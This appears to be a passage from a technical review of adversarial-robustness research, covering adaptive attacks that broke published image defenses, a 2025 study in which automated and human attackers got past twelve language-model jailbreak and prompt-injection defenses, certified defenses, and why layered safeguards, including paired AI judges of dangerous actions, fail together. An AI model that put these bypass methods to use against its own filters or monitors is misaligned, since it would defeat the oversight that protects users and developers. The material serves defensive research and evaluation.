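| 4/255 (about 0.016) | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add five to ten percentage points of robust accuracy. When the attacker averaged the gradients, the noisy networks did worse than the ones without noise. Popovic and colleagues found the same reversal in all 16 of their comparisons, which covered several ways of adding the noise and a second type of network. Most of the remaining robustness must have come from adversarial training, since the networks without noise were at least as robust.

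The argument has a gap because Popovic and colleagues relied on the original paper for the claim that the defense passes the checklist, and did not report all five tests for their own networks. Their figures do rule out the first sign, because ten-step PGD beat the one-step attack every time.

The checklist probably came back clean because the noise weakened the gradient without destroying it. PGD could still make progress, so it beat one-step attacks and would gain from a larger limit. The five signs detect attacks that have broken down, so they missed one that fell short by up to 18 percentage points. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT attack to the checklist, but note that some cases of masking may still go undetected.

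## Adaptive tests that were not strong enough

The failures of 2017 and 2018 changed how researchers tested their defenses. According to Tramèr and colleagues, designers had run adaptive attacks on almost none of the defenses in the 2017 study and on a third of those in the 2018 study. By 2020 nearly every new paper reported such a test. Tramèr's team then re-examined thirteen of the newer defenses and got past all of them.

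### Thirteen defenses in 2020

All thirteen defenses came from ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, so independent reviewers had found them sound. When two defenses relied on the same idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way, Tramèr and colleagues took only one. They reported the result for every defense they picked, so none was left out because it withstood their attacks. But they chose the defenses to cover distinct ideas, not at random, so the failure of all thirteen is not an estimate of how often published defenses fail.

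"Nearly all" is a slight overstatement, since three of the papers had no explicit adaptive test, according to the chapters on individual defenses. All thirteen papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers. The new attacks used only PGD, BPDA, EOT and a few other published methods. The designers of twelve of the defenses confirmed the results.

In many of the original tests, researchers took an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defense and ran it on the new one with little change. This made it a fixed attack, even if it was still called adaptive.

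### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao and colleagues (2020) built k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that deliberately spoils gradients. An ordinary network typically passes on every positive value in a layer and sets the rest to zero. A network with this defense passes on only the k largest values in each layer, which was a tenth of them in the version with the best reported results.

For example, a layer with k equal to 2 might hold the values 0.90, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.10. It passes on 0.90 and 0.52 and sets the other two to 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the third value to 0.53, the third output jumps from 0 to 0.53 and the second drops from 0.52 to 0. The gradient at the original picture doesn't reflect this jump, because the third value has no effect on the output until it becomes one of the two largest.

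On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 0.031 per pixel, Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% robust accuracy for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% with adversarial training. They ran gradient attacks for 20 to 40 steps. They also ran a transfer attack, in which they built adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network and tried them on the defended one. They considered this the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time and so can hardly refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

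They began with PGD at 400 steps. The loss jumped around instead of climbing, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the network's output as the input moved in a random direction. Even over a change of only 0.1% in the input, the plot showed short flat stretches with a jump at the end of each. A gradient computed on one stretch gives no information about the next.

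The attack that worked averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the picture. Leaving aside a constant factor, the direction of each step was

$$g(x) = \underset{\delta}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where δ is random noise with a standard deviation equal to the limit. This resembles EOT, except that the defense makes no random choices and the attacker supplies the randomness. A hundred such steps take two million gradients per picture. Accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinarily trained network and to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The same type of network keeps over 40% with adversarial training alone, so the defense had destroyed robustness that was already there.

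### A detector that adds noise

Roth and colleagues (2019) based a detector, *The Odds are Odd*, on the idea that adversarial examples are less stable than natural pictures when someone adds random noise. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Call the gap between the winning score and a rival's score the lead. The detector adds noise to the picture many times and measures how far the lead falls on average:

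$$\mathrm{fall} = \mathrm{lead}(x) - \underset{\delta}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \mathrm{lead}(x+\delta)$$

If the fall exceeds a threshold for any rival class, the detector rejects the picture. The numbers below are invented and assume a threshold of 3.

| Picture | Lead | Average lead with noise | Fall | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5 | 4 | 1 | accepts |
| Altered by PGD | 30 | 12 | 18 | rejects |
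| Altered as little as possible | 0.2 | −6 | 6.2 | rejects |
| Altered to have ordinary scores | 5 | 4 | 1 | accepts |

PGD pushes the wrong class's score as high as it can, which produces an abnormally large lead over the other classes. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just past the point where the label flips, so noise easily flips the label back. Either property can reveal an attack, but an adversarial example doesn't need to have either one.

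Roth and colleagues reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.031. They also tried PGD combined with EOT, the standard attack on a randomized defense. It made the altered pictures more stable under noise but left the wrong class's lead over the others far too large, so its success rate stayed low.

Tramèr and colleagues instead took an unaltered picture from another class and searched for a change that would give the attacked picture the same scores. The classifier got every attacked picture wrong, and the detector caught 17% of them. A more compute-intensive version of the detector, which used ten sources of noise, caught only 10%, because its thresholds had to be looser to keep the false alarm rate the same. When they applied EOT to this new goal, detection dropped to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejected natural pictures.

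Both teams used EOT but averaged different quantities. The attack may not work when the defense is used with an adversarially trained classifier, because matching scores in this way is hard on such a classifier. Tramèr's team left that combination as an open question.

### When a higher loss is not a better attack

An attacker cannot optimize for success directly, because the label either changes or it does not, and a yes-or-no outcome has no useful gradient. The attacker instead tries to maximize a loss that should increase as the attack gets closer to succeeding. Gradient masking prevents the attacker from finding how to increase this loss. If the loss is badly chosen, though, the attacker can maximize it and still fail. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and found that many of the original tests had used inconsistent losses.

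Their clearest case is a defense they had expected to survive. Yin and colleagues (2020) used adversarial training to train one detector per class. The system labeled a picture with the class whose detector gave the highest score, or rejected the picture if even that score was low. The design was simple and showed no sign of masking, and Yin and colleagues had written an adaptive attack for it, which maximized the highest score among the wrong classes.

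Suppose the true class is "cat" and the attacker considers two possible changes.

| | Cat | Dog | Bird | Original loss (best wrong score) | Dog's score minus the best other score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | cat |
| Change A | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | −3 | cat |
| Change B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | dog |

Change A produces twice the loss of change B, so the original attack would choose it, but it achieves nothing because it raises every score by the same amount. The replacement loss, in the sixth column, selects change B. Once the target class has the highest score, the new attack continues to raise that score so that the system does not reject the picture. The attack repeats this for each wrong class and keeps the best result.

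With the false alarm rate at 5%, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. In a second version of the system, a separate classifier chooses the label and only the detector for that label has to accept the picture. The original attack had raised the highest score among the wrong classes' detectors, even when that score did not affect the result. With a corrected loss, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. Doubling the number of steps and using ten random starts lowered it by only about one more percentage point, so some of the robustness was probably real.

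### Too few steps and other ordinary mistakes

Other tests failed for more mundane reasons. Pang and colleagues (2019) trained several networks together to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes, so that one change to an image would be less likely to fool them all. They tested the group with several attacks, but three of these were close variants and ran for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues started from the designers' code, with changes limited to 0.01 per pixel on CIFAR-10, and gradually strengthened the attack.

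| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Designers' result | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three random starts per picture | 7% |
| Add an attack that works differently | 5% |
| Repeat that attack on the remaining pictures | 0% |

Changing the size and number of the attack's steps eliminated more than half of the reported robustness. These settings have nothing to do with the defense's design. A tester who had kept adding steps until the model's accuracy stopped falling would have noticed that the reported robustness was too high.

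Another defense, Mixup Inference, blends each incoming picture with randomly chosen others and averages the network's scores. Its designers tested it by running several complete attacks and averaging the resulting changes to the picture, which left accuracy at about 57%. Averaging attacks that had each failed produced a weak attack. Tramèr's team instead averaged the gradient within every step of the attack, and accuracy fell to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the same network without the blending.

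ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture, so an attack has to handle both randomness and a step that blocks the gradient. The designers used BPDA to deal with the blocked gradient and repeated the whole attack from different starting points to deal with the randomness. Adding EOT lowered accuracy from 35% to 15%, and from 50% to 32% for the version with adversarial training.

Verma and Swami (2019) combined many small classifiers and reported nearly 40% accuracy against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was a warning sign, because such an attack can turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no classifier can sort identical grey squares into ten classes with more than about 10% accuracy. Verma and Swami nonetheless presented their results as evidence that the defense did not rely on gradient masking. Their code contained redundant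 logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. Without those, and with a few standard improvements to the attack, accuracy at a limit of 0.031 dropped from 57% to under 5%.

### AutoAttack and the case for automation

A standard program could prevent many of these mistakes. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, which runs several different attacks. It needs no settings from the user, so nobody can accidentally weaken it by choosing too few steps or the wrong step size.

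Tramèr and colleagues call AutoAttack the state of the art among automated attacks, but they deny that any such tool can test a defense thoroughly. AutoAttack had been run on four of the thirteen defenses they studied, and it only partly broke two that their own attacks broke completely. It also could not run directly on many of the others, such as the detectors. They argue informally that, in general, for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that happens to stop it. For example, the rounding step stops PGD without removing a single adversarial example.

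The argument is sound for any fixed program, but it does not rule out software that studies each new defense and writes a new attack for it. Such software was hardly practical in 2020.

A fixed suite of attacks makes results comparable. Public leaderboards put every image classifier through the same predefined attacks. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) credit these leaderboards with drawing attention to the defenses that worked. The leaderboards also barred defenses with random or non-differentiable parts, which in effect limited automated testing to the cases where it is most reliable.

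Testers also have to check the software that runs an attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 gradient-based attacks on nine networks, with the same query budget for each. It scored each attack by how closely it matched the best result found by all the attacks together, at every size of change. APGD, a refinement of PGD that is part of AutoAttack, was among the strongest, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Such gaps often have small causes, such as a different number of restarts or a different loss. Two testers could therefore both run APGD on the same model and report very different robust accuracy.

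A low score from an automated suite is conclusive and takes little effort to get. A high score is reasonable evidence of robustness for a plain classifier with usable gradients, but weak evidence for anything more unusual. Hand-built attacks can break defenses that the suite misses, but they can also contain errors, as Carlini's faulty copy of stochastic activation pruning shows. It makes sense to run the suite first and build attacks by hand only for defenses that pass.

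### Twelve language-model defenses in 2025

Researchers developed new defenses for language models but kept their old habits of testing. The defenses address two problems. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something its developer has ruled out. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user's interests.

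Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that most evaluations of such defenses either reuse a fixed list of known attack prompts or run a generic search with little computation. They consider this worse than how defenses were evaluated in image research a decade earlier. To show what these evaluations miss, they attacked twelve published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

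They used automated attacks based on gradients, reinforcement learning and search. For each defense they chose the attack they thought most likely to work and gave it ample computing time. They tested each defense on the benchmark from its original paper and sometimes added another. They also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to defeat defenses by hand.

| Approach | Attack success rate with adaptive automated attacks |
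|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tried; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate model that filters inputs or outputs | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: above 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A check that relies on information hidden from the attacker | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: bypassed in every case |

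The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate on the same benchmark. Even PIGuard, which blocked the largest share of adaptive attacks, let through seven in ten of them.

The rates can't be used to rank the defenses because the benchmarks differ. The attackers also had good information. For example, the automated attack on the filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider may not get. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand to make sure it had not merely exploited a flaw in the automatic scoring.

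The three defenses trained on known attacks failed in a way already seen in image research. A network trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist those attacks and few others, which is why adversarial training keeps computing new ones as the network changes.

Human testers succeeded in every scenario and produced 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers' combined success rate was 100%. A defense can therefore withstand a good automated search and still fail against one of many human testers. Because the human result combines everyone's attempts, it doesn't show that a typical person beats the software.

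This reverses the experience with images, where a short program finds adversarial changes far better than any person could. The gradient is a poor guide for text because words, unlike pixels, don't vary smoothly, and small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. One well-known automated attack makes about 256,000 queries to the model (512 in each of 500 rounds) to optimize a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The evidence from language models therefore supports Tramèr's side of the argument about automation more strongly than the evidence from images did, although the automated attacks were good enough to break most of the twelve defenses on their own.

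Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr helped lead both this study and the one from 2020, so the two are not independent in outlook. Each team also chose which defenses to attack. However, a working attack is easy to check, and it is valid even if the people who found it expected to find one.

### The cost of checking

Eight months before this study appeared, Schwinn and colleagues counted more than 50 defenses from leading conferences that outside researchers had broken. They expected few studies like this one for language models, because the models are expensive to run, the attacks are inefficient, and many researchers would lack the money or the incentive to test other people's work.

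The twelve broken defenses count against the prediction, but not decisively. The team that broke them included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and could call on hundreds of volunteers, resources that few university groups can match. One large study by well-funded laboratories could happen even if nobody re-examines most defenses. In that case, an unbroken defense may simply be one that no one has seriously attacked. Schwinn's group promised to revisit its arguments a year or more after publication.

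Money is only part of the difficulty. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that attacks and defenses for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those for image classifiers. They say another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote this ICML paper, *Position*, which had already circulated in 2025.

The first difficulty is defining a successful attack, because people disagree about whether a paragraph of text is harmful, whereas an image classifier's label is either right or wrong. Text also has no natural counterpart to ε, since the attacker may write anything and a harmful reply is harmful whatever the question looked like.

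Because people cannot read every output, researchers usually have another language model judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues describe how these judges can err in both directions. Many count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even a useless one, which makes a defense look worse than it is. If the defense includes an output filter that resembles the judge, the filter blocks what the judge would have flagged, and the defense gets a nearly perfect score even if both miss harmful outputs. Measuring how much a defense reduces a model's usefulness is no easier, but it is necessary because a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe and useless. Companies also change their models without notice, so a second team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system.

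Schwinn and colleagues add that one of the most useful checks from image research does not work for language models. An image attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, so if it fails, the tester knows that the attack is broken. Attacks on language models already have no such limit, yet automated ones typically succeed well under 100% of the time even against undefended models. When one fails, the tester therefore cannot use this check to tell whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak.

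They propose to restore the check with artificial problems. For example, a developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives one hidden input. The tester then knows that a successful input exists, so if the attack does not find it, the attack is at fault. Testers could measure progress on such puzzles without a judge having to decide what counts as harm. Schwinn's group concedes that a method can do well on puzzles and still miss real attacks. People have got past the safeguards of most leading models with simple rewordings that automated attacks had not found.

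Developers point out that newer models are measurably harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues grant that this may be true, but argue that the gain is mostly against average attempts and that most models still produce harmful output under some attack. This matters more as models become more capable, because a single successful attack can then do more damage.

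## Defenses that kept part of their robustness

Two of the nine defenses in the 2018 study kept their claimed robustness, and both were forms of adversarial training. The stronger one, by Mądry and colleagues, still classified 47% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly when attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.031. An undefended network gets essentially none right against such attacks. Other researchers have since raised the 47% to almost 74%. Certified defenses, which come with a proof of their robustness, have also lasted, but they reduce accuracy more than adversarial training does.

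### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the loss L small, on average, over the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small on the worst altered version of each picture. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \underset{(x,y)}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[\ \max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

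where δ is the change to picture x, δᵢ is the change to pixel i, and y is the true label. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. If the developer could bring the whole expression close to zero, practically no change within the limit would fool the network on those pictures, however the attacker searched for it.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD stands in for the perfect attacker. Each time a picture comes up in training, the program does the following:

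1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the picture.
2. Run a few steps of PGD (seven, for CIFAR-10) against the network as it is at that moment.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture.

Danskin's theorem justifies step 3 when the function is smooth and the inner maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds here, but the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training, which suggests that the method works anyway.

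Step 2 makes this different from training on a stored collection of adversarial examples. In the earlier linear example, the attack lowers the cat picture's score by 1.55, from 1.2 to −0.35. Suppose the developer stores that attack and retrains, and the retraining flips the signs of 250 of the 1,000 weights but leaves the unaltered picture's score at 1.2. The stored attack's changes to 250 pixels now raise the score, so the whole attack lowers it by only 0.775, to 0.425, and the label stays "cat". An attacker who reads the new weights can still lower the score by the full 1.55, to −0.35, so the retraining protects only against the stored pattern.

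Cascade adversarial training, the other 2018 defense that kept part of its robustness, trained a network partly on stored attacks. Its designers attacked a first network with an iterative method, added the results to the training data, and trained a second network on the enlarged set, computing only one-step attacks during that training. Against attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.015, the defense kept 16% accuracy, while Athalye and colleagues reported over 70% for ordinary adversarial training at the same limit. The designers' claim held up because they had tested the defense with a strong attack and reported the low accuracy.

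One-step attacks are also weaker, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of storing attacks. Mądry and colleagues found that a network trained only on one-step attacks overfits to the narrow set of pictures they produce and, at larger limits, has no resistance to PGD. Training therefore needs attacks that are strong as well as newly generated.

The network also has to be large, because giving the same label to a whole neighbourhood around each picture takes a more complicated boundary between classes than separating the pictures themselves. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every input to the same class, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size.

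### From 44% to 74%

Stronger attacks have only slightly reduced the measured robustness of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, the 2018 study measured 47%, and the RobustBench leaderboard lists the model at 44.04%. The variation may come from slight differences in model copies and settings. Thermometer encoding, by comparison, lost 50 percentage points of robust accuracy in one re-evaluation, even when combined with adversarial training.

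RobustBench ranks image classifiers mainly by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 model for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel had 73.71% robust accuracy and classified 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly. The model came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table shows the best listed model from selected years.

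| Year of publication | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| *Ordinary training, for comparison* | 94.78% | 0.0% |

Much of the recent gain came with more training data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, while the 2023 model used 50 million synthetic ones and the 2024 model used 300 million. The April 2026 list has no entries from after 2024, which could mean that progress had stalled or only that fewer people were submitting models.

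Because an automated suite can miss weaknesses, RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks. One such result changed the top of the table by lowering the score of MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's inner values. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appeared to raise the 2024 model from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack using BPDA then lowered the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the model without the add-on. The same happened with the 2023 model, which scored 71.07% alone and 68.94% with MeanSparse. PixelDefend likewise added nothing to an adversarially trained network in the 2018 study. In all these combinations, the remaining robustness came from adversarial training.

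### What the robustness costs

Each step of adversarial training with a ten-step attack costs about nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train their best model, for pictures only 32 pixels wide. To see how much further computation could go, they trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, it is

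$$\mathrm{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the size of the network, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. A larger network shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but E remains however much the developer spends. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what the best model used. An extrapolation over that distance can easily be wrong, and a better training method could change the constants. It does suggest that buying more computers will not finish the job.

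In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their model, and estimated that human accuracy also levels off near 90%. About one altered picture in ten no longer fits its original label. A picture of a horse that the attacker has changed by at most 8/255 per pixel may no longer look like a horse, but the benchmark still counts "horse" as the only right answer. It may therefore be fairer to compare the leading model's 73.71% with 90% than with 100%.

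Defended models are also less accurate on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with undefended networks of the same or a closely related design. The defended models averaged 87.49% accuracy on unaltered pictures, about 7.6 percentage points below the undefended ones. For the 41 models matched with an undefended network of exactly the same design, the gap was 7.9 points. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes instead of ten, the gap for exact matches was about 14 points.

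Even the best defended models lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures. The leading defended model gets 6.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, whereas the best undefended model of any design gets 0.5% wrong. A company that used the defended model would get about twelve times as many everyday errors, even if it rarely faced attackers.

### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee. PGD may miss the worst change in training and in testing, so 73.71% is only an upper bound on the leader's true robust accuracy. A certified defense gives a lower bound, because it proves for a given picture that no change within some limit can alter the label.

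The certified defense that scales most easily to large networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put on an exact footing. It turns any existing classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one that works by voting:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh random noise to each, drawn for every pixel from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
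2. Run the base classifier on each noisy copy.
3. Return the label that comes up most often.

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's label then stays the same for every change smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

measured as straight-line distance. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of a bell curve lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its middle, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

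With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker staying within that radius could change one colour value by 0.64, or a thousand by 0.02 each, without changing the label.

The proof works because changing the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily and the vote cannot shift far. Cohen and colleagues identified the base classifier whose vote would fall fastest, one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change δ. In a two-class problem, its probability of still giving the winning label is

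$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example, the worst-case probability falls from 90% to 74% when the attacker moves the picture by 0.32, and to 50%, a tie, at 0.64. Any other base classifier with the same starting probability does at least as well. The argument doesn't depend on gradients or on how the attacker found the change, so a better search algorithm cannot invalidate it.

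The guarantee depends on probabilities that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them by sampling. If the base classifier gives the same label to all of 1,000 noisy copies, p_A is at least 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23 with σ = 0.5. With 100,000 copies, if the classifier still gives all of them the same label, the radius rises to 1.91, but a single picture then takes a hundred times as much computation. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong because the sample was misleading.

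Cohen and colleagues certified classifiers on full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other certified defense could handle at the time. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius.

| Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
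| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture, so ordinary accuracy falls. Even the accuracy in the last row is far above the 0.1% that random guessing would get on ImageNet, but few users would accept it.

A certificate also doesn't guarantee that the label is right. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if a model is confidently wrong about a picture, the certificate guarantees only that it will stay wrong on nearby pictures. Certified accuracy therefore has to count correctness separately.

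### Certificates without sampling

Developers can avoid the sampling by building a network whose scores provably change by at most L for each unit of distance the input moves. If the winning score leads the next one by m, no change to the input smaller than m / (√2 · L) can alter the label. With L = 1 and a lead of 0.9, the radius is 0.64, as in the smoothing example, but the network runs only once and the guarantee is certain.

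Keeping L small restricts what the network can learn. One such network, with 136 million parameters, classifies 71.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and has 49.0% certified accuracy at a distance of 0.42. *LipNeXt* (2026) extended the approach to billions of parameters and beat earlier networks on almost every measure, but not on CIFAR-10 certified accuracy at that distance. Making its networks still larger raised accuracy on unaltered pictures but lowered certified accuracy, until the developers added synthetic training pictures.

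RobustBench includes one certified model in its per-pixel ranking, a small network from 2020 that classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. It is provably robust on 32.24% of the test pictures, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. The top-ranked model, which is uncertified, scores 73.71%, but nobody knows how far below that its true robust accuracy lies.

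### Changes outside the stated set

Every figure in this section holds only for one kind of change, up to a specific size. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attacker exceeded that limit. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change larger than the smoothing radius R, some base classifier with the same vote shares would give a different label, so the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

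A guarantee for one measure of distance may not cover another. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. Changing each of them by 0.031, which RobustBench's limit allows, moves the picture a straight-line distance of about 1.7, well beyond a certified radius of 0.64.

Some changes that people barely notice are very large by both measures. Shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel reverses the colour of every pixel. An attacker can also alter the colours, add artificial fog or snow, or exploit the way JPEG compression distorts an image.

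*Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that tested defenses against a wide range of attacks, including defenses trained on several kinds of attack at once and others meant to generalize to unforeseen kinds. The best defense was 3.30% accurate against the attack that hurt it most. Dai and colleagues doubt that a single model can resist every present and future kind of attack, and propose that designers also plan how to update a model quickly when a new kind appears.

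The detectors of 2017 and the prompt filters of 2025 countered attacks their designers already knew, and attackers got past them while staying within the limits the designers had set. Randomized smoothing's guarantee covers every change within its radius, known or unknown, so an attacker can succeed only by going outside that radius. Adversarial training aims for the same protection without a proof, and years of stronger attacks have lowered the accuracy of Mądry's model under attack by only a few percentage points. Neither method offers any assurance against an attacker who can use a different kind of change.

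## Combining several weak defenses

A common reply to this record is that no single defense has to be perfect. Several imperfect defenses may still be strong together if an attacker has to get past them all in a row. Engineers call this defense in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that nuclear safety depends on it and that OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its safety work.

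The case for it is arithmetic. Suppose a system has five layers of defense, and each misses an attack with probability 0.1. If the probabilities multiply, all five miss the same attack with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. An attacker who makes a thousand separate attempts then gets through at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.1^5)^{1000} \approx 0.01$$

Layers that each fail one time in ten would therefore keep out a thousand attempts 99% of the time.

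Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the layers fail independently, so that a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance that the next will miss too. If all five miss the same attacks, the chance of getting past them stays at 0.1, and four of the layers are useless. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A new layer's worth depends mostly on how much its failures overlap with those of the layers already in place.

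### Why layers fail together

Layers can fail together even if nothing connects them, simply because some attacks are harder to spot than others. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, wrote this down for two intrusion detectors, A and B:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = Q_A Q_B + \mathrm{cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

Q is the average share of attacks that a detector misses, and θ is its chance of missing one particular attack. The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It can be large even when the two detectors' misses are independent for each particular attack.

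For example, suppose half of all attacks are easy to spot and half are hard, and each of the five layers misses 1% of the easy ones and 19% of the hard ones. Each layer still misses 10% on average, but many more attacks get through all five than multiplying those averages would suggest.

| Five layers that each miss 10% on average | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 |
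|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.001% | 1% |
| Half the attacks easy to spot, half hard | 0.012% | 12% |
| The same, but the attacker uses only the hard kind | 0.025% | 22% |
| All layers miss the same attacks | 10% | almost certain |

The third row is the one that matters for security, because an attacker, unlike an accident, can choose the conditions in which all the safeguards are weak.

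Littlewood and Strigini say that claims of independence are "rarely (if ever) correct". But layers with different weaknesses can do better than independent ones. Suppose one layer misses 1% of one kind of attack and 19% of another, and a second layer has the opposite weakness. Each misses 10% on average, so independence would let 1% of attacks past both, but this pair misses only 0.19% of either kind. The attacker also gains nothing by choosing one kind over the other. To combine layers this way, the designer has to know in some detail how each one fails. Extra copies of the same layer offer much less. An attacker who must guess a separate password for each of thirteen servers has thirteen times the work, but a single flaw in software that all the servers run gives access to every one.

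Experiments support the doubt that layered defenses fail independently. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same for programs written by different AI models, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half as much as expected. The kind of layer also matters. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports tests of paired layers with no adaptive attacker. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. In the same tests, a judge paired with a set of fixed rules came close to independence.

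### Three combinations against an adaptive attacker

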